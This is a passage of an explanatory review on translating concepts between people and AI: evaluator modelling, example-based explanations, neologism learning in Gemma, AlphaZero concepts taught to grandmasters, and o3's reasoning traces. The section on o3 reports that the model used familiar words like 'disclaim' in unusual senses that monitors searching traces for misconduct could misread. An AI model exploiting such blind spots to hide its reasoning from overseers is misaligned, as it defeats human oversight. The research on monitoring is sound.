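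For practical use, Lang and Forré propose taking a large model's internal activity as the features. They cite sparse autoencoders as evidence that human concepts are weighted sums of such activity. The theory requires an exact translation, but the evidence so far falls short of that because Chanin and colleagues' dictionary entries did not activate on some of the words they seemed to represent. The model must also reproduce the evaluator's mistakes, which it might do if prompted to think like a typical evaluator or if researchers use an earlier, less capable version. Lang and Forré call this the most speculative part of their proposal and have not tested it experimentally.

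If the proposal worked, it would avoid a condition of the impossibility theorem, because the model's reward would no longer be the evaluator's own judgment. But an error in the description of what the evaluator believes would lead to the wrong values, and the ratings might not reveal the error.

### Explanations made of examples

Translation can also go the other way, from the model's categories to people. Some tools for explaining image classifiers show a set of picture fragments that produce similar activity in the network, and leave people to work out what the fragments have in common. Müller (2025), in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, tested how people judge such explanations. (XAI stands for explainable AI.)

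The 33 participants saw 60 railway scenes that an AI system had supposedly classified as dangerous or not. Müller had chosen the classifications and assembled the explanations by hand. Each explanation had five fragments meant to show what the system had detected. For a scene of someone walking on the tracks, a precise explanation showed five people walking on tracks, a generalization showed people doing various things on tracks, and a "wrong action" explanation showed five people standing on tracks. Participants rated the system's performance from 0 to 100 and gave each explanation a short label.

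| Explanation | Position relative to the tracks | Action | Average rating | Labels that named an action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | same as in scene | same as in scene | 62.8 | 56% |
| Generalization | same | varied | 54.8 | 37% |
| Wrong action | same | different, but consistent | 56.6 | 35% |
| Wrong position | varied | same | 39.9 | 37% |
| Irrelevant (such as red clothing) | none | varied | 31.9 | 31% |

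People rated generalizations lower than precise explanations, and about the same as explanations that consistently showed the wrong action. Müller had expected generalizations to be rated as highly as precise explanations, since they suggest that the system has learned that being on the tracks is what matters. People did notice mistakes about the more important feature, a person's position relative to the tracks.

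People may not have paid attention to the actions, which most of the labels left out. They may also have thought the fragments were supposed to be as alike as possible, because their comments on variety were almost always critical. Or the precise explanations may already have been general enough for them, since those also showed different people in different places.

Another possible explanation for the equal ratings is that someone standing on the tracks is in much the same danger as someone walking on them, so a system that confuses the two can still judge danger correctly. Equal ratings therefore don't prove that people couldn't tell a generalization from a mistake. The participants were also novices, and Müller notes that train drivers pay more attention to what people are doing.

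The experiment shows a weakness of explaining by example. Five people standing on tracks fit the category "standing on tracks", the broader "being on tracks" and many others, so the fragments don't show how broad the category is. Müller suggests adding a phrase such as "being on tracks" to the pictures, which works when people already have words for the category.

### New words

When no existing word fits a concept, researchers could invent one. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people and models need new words for each other's concepts. A useful word is general enough to apply in more than a few cases but specific enough to be informative. A new word also helps people avoid the common mistake of assuming that a model's concept matches the human one it resembles. In 2017, for example, OpenAI researchers found a unit in a language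 model that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and named it the "sentiment neuron". Calling its concept "sentiment-M" would have reminded people that it may differ from human sentiment in ways nobody has examined.

Researchers can teach a model a new word by adding an entry to its vocabulary. They put the word into requests and pair each request with an answer that fits the intended meaning and one that doesn't. Training then adjusts only the list of numbers that represents the word, so that the fitting answers become more likely. Because all the model's other parameters stay fixed, the model behaves exactly as before when the word is absent, and the word can only bring out behavior the model was already capable of.

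In two of their three experiments, they taught Google's Gemma new words for human concepts. One concept was keeping to a requested length, such as 600 to 1,000 words. With ordinary wording, Gemma never kept to the length on the test requests, but it succeeded much more often when the new word replaced "ensure" in the instruction. The other concept was variety. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always chose 5 or 7, so 100 guesses had only about a 20 percent chance of including a randomly chosen target. Ten random guesses would have had a 69 percent chance. The new word for variety made Gemma's guesses far more varied.

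The third experiment tested communication from the model to people. Gemma scored several of its own answers to each request, and the researchers trained a new word on the difference between the best and the worst. They then asked for answers that were "extremely" or "extremely not" what the word meant. Gemma gave the first kind an average score of 3.8 out of 5 and the second kind 3.2, although the training had never included the word "not". When someone asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely not good in this sense, Gemma refused, saying it couldn't provide unsafe recipes. So its category of bad answers includes refusals, but the scores had already shown this because refusals often got the lowest ones. The experiment is better evidence that a new word can combine with ordinary English than that such a word reveals something unknown.

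### Asking the model what the word means

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, found that a model can often explain a new word it has been taught, even though its training included no definitions. They taught a small version of Gemma seven words, each with 2,100 examples, and asked it a series of questions about each word. Another model condensed the answers into a single instruction. The researchers then replaced the word with this instruction and measured whether it had the same effect, a check they call plug-in evaluation.

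The table shows the results on new questions. A score of 0 means the answers were no different from usual, and 100 means they had the property as strongly as the training examples did.

| What the training examples had in common | New word | Explanation | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36 | 39 | 24 |
| Short answers | 105 | 110 | 58 |
| One-sentence answers | 98 | 98 | 86 |
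| Frequent use of "like" | 103 | 32 | 5 |
| Flattery | 103 | 100 | 33 |
| Refusals | 95 | 76 | 44 |
| Wrong answers | 103 | 127 | 24 |
| Average | 92 | 83 | 39 |

On average, the explanations worked nearly as well as the words, but a high score does not show that the two mean the same thing. The explanation of the word for wrong answers was an instruction to produce random words, strings of characters, incomplete sentences and spelling mistakes. A judge model rated the resulting answers even more wrong than the training examples. But gibberish and wrong answers are different categories, and a person who relied on the explanation would not expect a fluent, plausible falsehood. To compare the categories, researchers would have to check whether the word and its explanation produce the same kinds of wrong answer.

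Some of the one-word synonyms were stranger, and Hewitt and colleagues call these machine-only synonyms. In an informal experiment, Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for a new word that had come to mean one-sentence answers. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average length of Gemma's answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median length from 37 sentences to 4 in Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model that had never seen the new word. Another machine-only synonym, "unrivaled", moved answers a quarter of the way to flattery.

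The researchers' claim that people would not read "lack" in this way rests on their own impression, and someone asked for a "lack" answer might well guess that it should be meager. The association transferred to a second model, which suggests that it isn't specific to one network. But Gemma and Gemini come from the same company, so testing models from other developers would better show how widely machines share it.

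The method can also name categories for which people have no word. In another experiment, the researchers trained three words together, for answers that were short, full of numbers, or given a higher probability by Gemini than a reference answer. People have no everyday concept of the last property. Gemma produced such answers 67 percent of the time when the request used the new word, and 28 percent when it contained five examples instead. For short answers, which people already have a word for, the examples worked better, at 92 percent compared with 74 percent for the new word.

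### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

People can also learn a machine's concepts without new words. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried this in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) with AlphaZero, a program that became stronger than any human at chess by playing against itself.

They began with positions where two late versions of the program preferred different moves. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with inferior lines that it had considered. They assumed that some concept explained the choice and looked for a direction v in the network's activity such that

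v · z_chosen ≥ v · z_inferior

at every step of the two lines. Here z is the network's representation of a position, and the method favors directions that use few of its numbers. (For ideas that work by preventing something, the inequality is reversed.)

Most of the directions were of no use for teaching. To find the useful ones, the researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions illustrating a concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This step eliminated 97.6 percent of the directions. The researchers then kept only directions that could be reconstructed better from positions in AlphaZero's games than from positions in human games, which removed 27.1 percent of those remaining and left fewer than 2 in 100 of the original directions.

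Four grandmasters then took part in a three-stage study. They first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. Next they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculations, and finally they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
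| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

These percentages are based on 12 puzzles per test for the first three players and 16 for the fourth. Together, the four players went from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52.

One concept combined improving one's own pieces with restricting the opponent's. In one puzzle for this concept, AlphaZero moved a bishop to invite a pawn attack, then retreated. The pawn's advance left a weakness that mattered many moves later. The grandmaster had moved the bishop directly to its final square. This player found none of AlphaZero's four moves for the concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards. The lesson on another concept, about valuing space over material, failed to teach it. A player found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before the lesson but missed it in another afterwards.

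The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the grandmasters' improvement came from the concepts. The later puzzles may have been easier, or the players may have got used to AlphaZero's style in general. The researchers could have given some grandmasters random positions to study. They made this comparison when teaching the earlier version of AlphaZero, which learned much less from random positions than from positions chosen for a concept.

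It is also unclear how far these concepts are new categories. Schut and colleagues often describe them as unusual combinations of familiar ideas, and suggest that AlphaZero differs from people in which ideas it treats as relevant to a position. A player who understands both space and king safety, but gives king safety more weight than AlphaZero does, has different priorities but may have the same categories. Either way, the players got better at predicting AlphaZero's moves, which is what the second demand requires, though they were among the best in the world and each worked slowly through a few puzzles.

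### Familiar words in unfamiliar senses

A model can also start using existing words in new ways without anyone intending it. Many recent models write out their reasoning before answering, and developers read these reasoning traces for signs of misconduct. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model had used ordinary English words, such as "disclaim" and "overshadow", in its traces where their usual meanings made little sense.

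A familiar word used in a different sense is harder to deal with than an invented word. Readers know to ask what an unknown word means, but they can easily read a familiar one in its usual sense and not notice the problem. A tool that searches traces for suspicious words would be prone to the same mistake.

The odd words may have a stable meaning that differs from ours, or they may be a verbal habit with no meaning. A version of plug-in evaluation could help to tell which. Researchers could replace the word in a trace with a proposed meaning, let the model continue, and compare the result with what happens when they keep the original word, substitute a different meaning, or delete the word. If only the proposed meaning leaves the model's later steps unchanged, it is probably about right. If the later steps stay the same under every replacement, including deletion, the word probably had no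 effect on them. The model's own explanation of the word would be a reasonable source of meanings to test, but it would not prove that any of them is correct.

### Do models already share our words?

One objection to adding new words is that language models learned from human text, so they may already have our vocabulary and need no additions to it. Hewitt and colleagues answer two versions of this objection in the paper that proposed new words.

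One objection to coining new words is that existing words can describe any concept, if necessary at length. Proponents largely accept this but reply that long descriptions are inconvenient. Without the word "house", people would have to describe a house every time they mentioned one, and could not form words like "houseboat". Later experiments largely support the objection. For five of the seven properties tested, a paragraph of ordinary English written by Gemma had almost the same effect as the new word. The clearest exception was the frequent use of "like", for which Gemma's explanation achieved 32 percent and the new word 103 percent. English can easily describe that habit, so the fault lay in Gemma's explanation and not in the language.

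The other version of the objection is that the differences will disappear as models improve. Hewitt and colleagues reply that adversarial examples are likely to persist, and that models with superhuman abilities will widen the gap because they do things people don't yet know how to do. But superhuman ability doesn't necessarily widen the gap, since a model can outperform people by using the same categories more accurately or by looking further ahead. AlphaZero provides little evidence about language models on this point, because it didn't learn from human games or text.

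Language models have a great deal in common with people because they learn from human text. Fedzechkina and colleagues found that even small models could match human judgments of word similarity almost as well as people match one another. This makes the first demand easier to meet, since a model that has learned the human distinctions can at least be asked about them. But a word may still cover different cases for the model than for people. For example, the word "lack" can make Gemma give a shorter recipe for tiramisu, which few of its users would expect.
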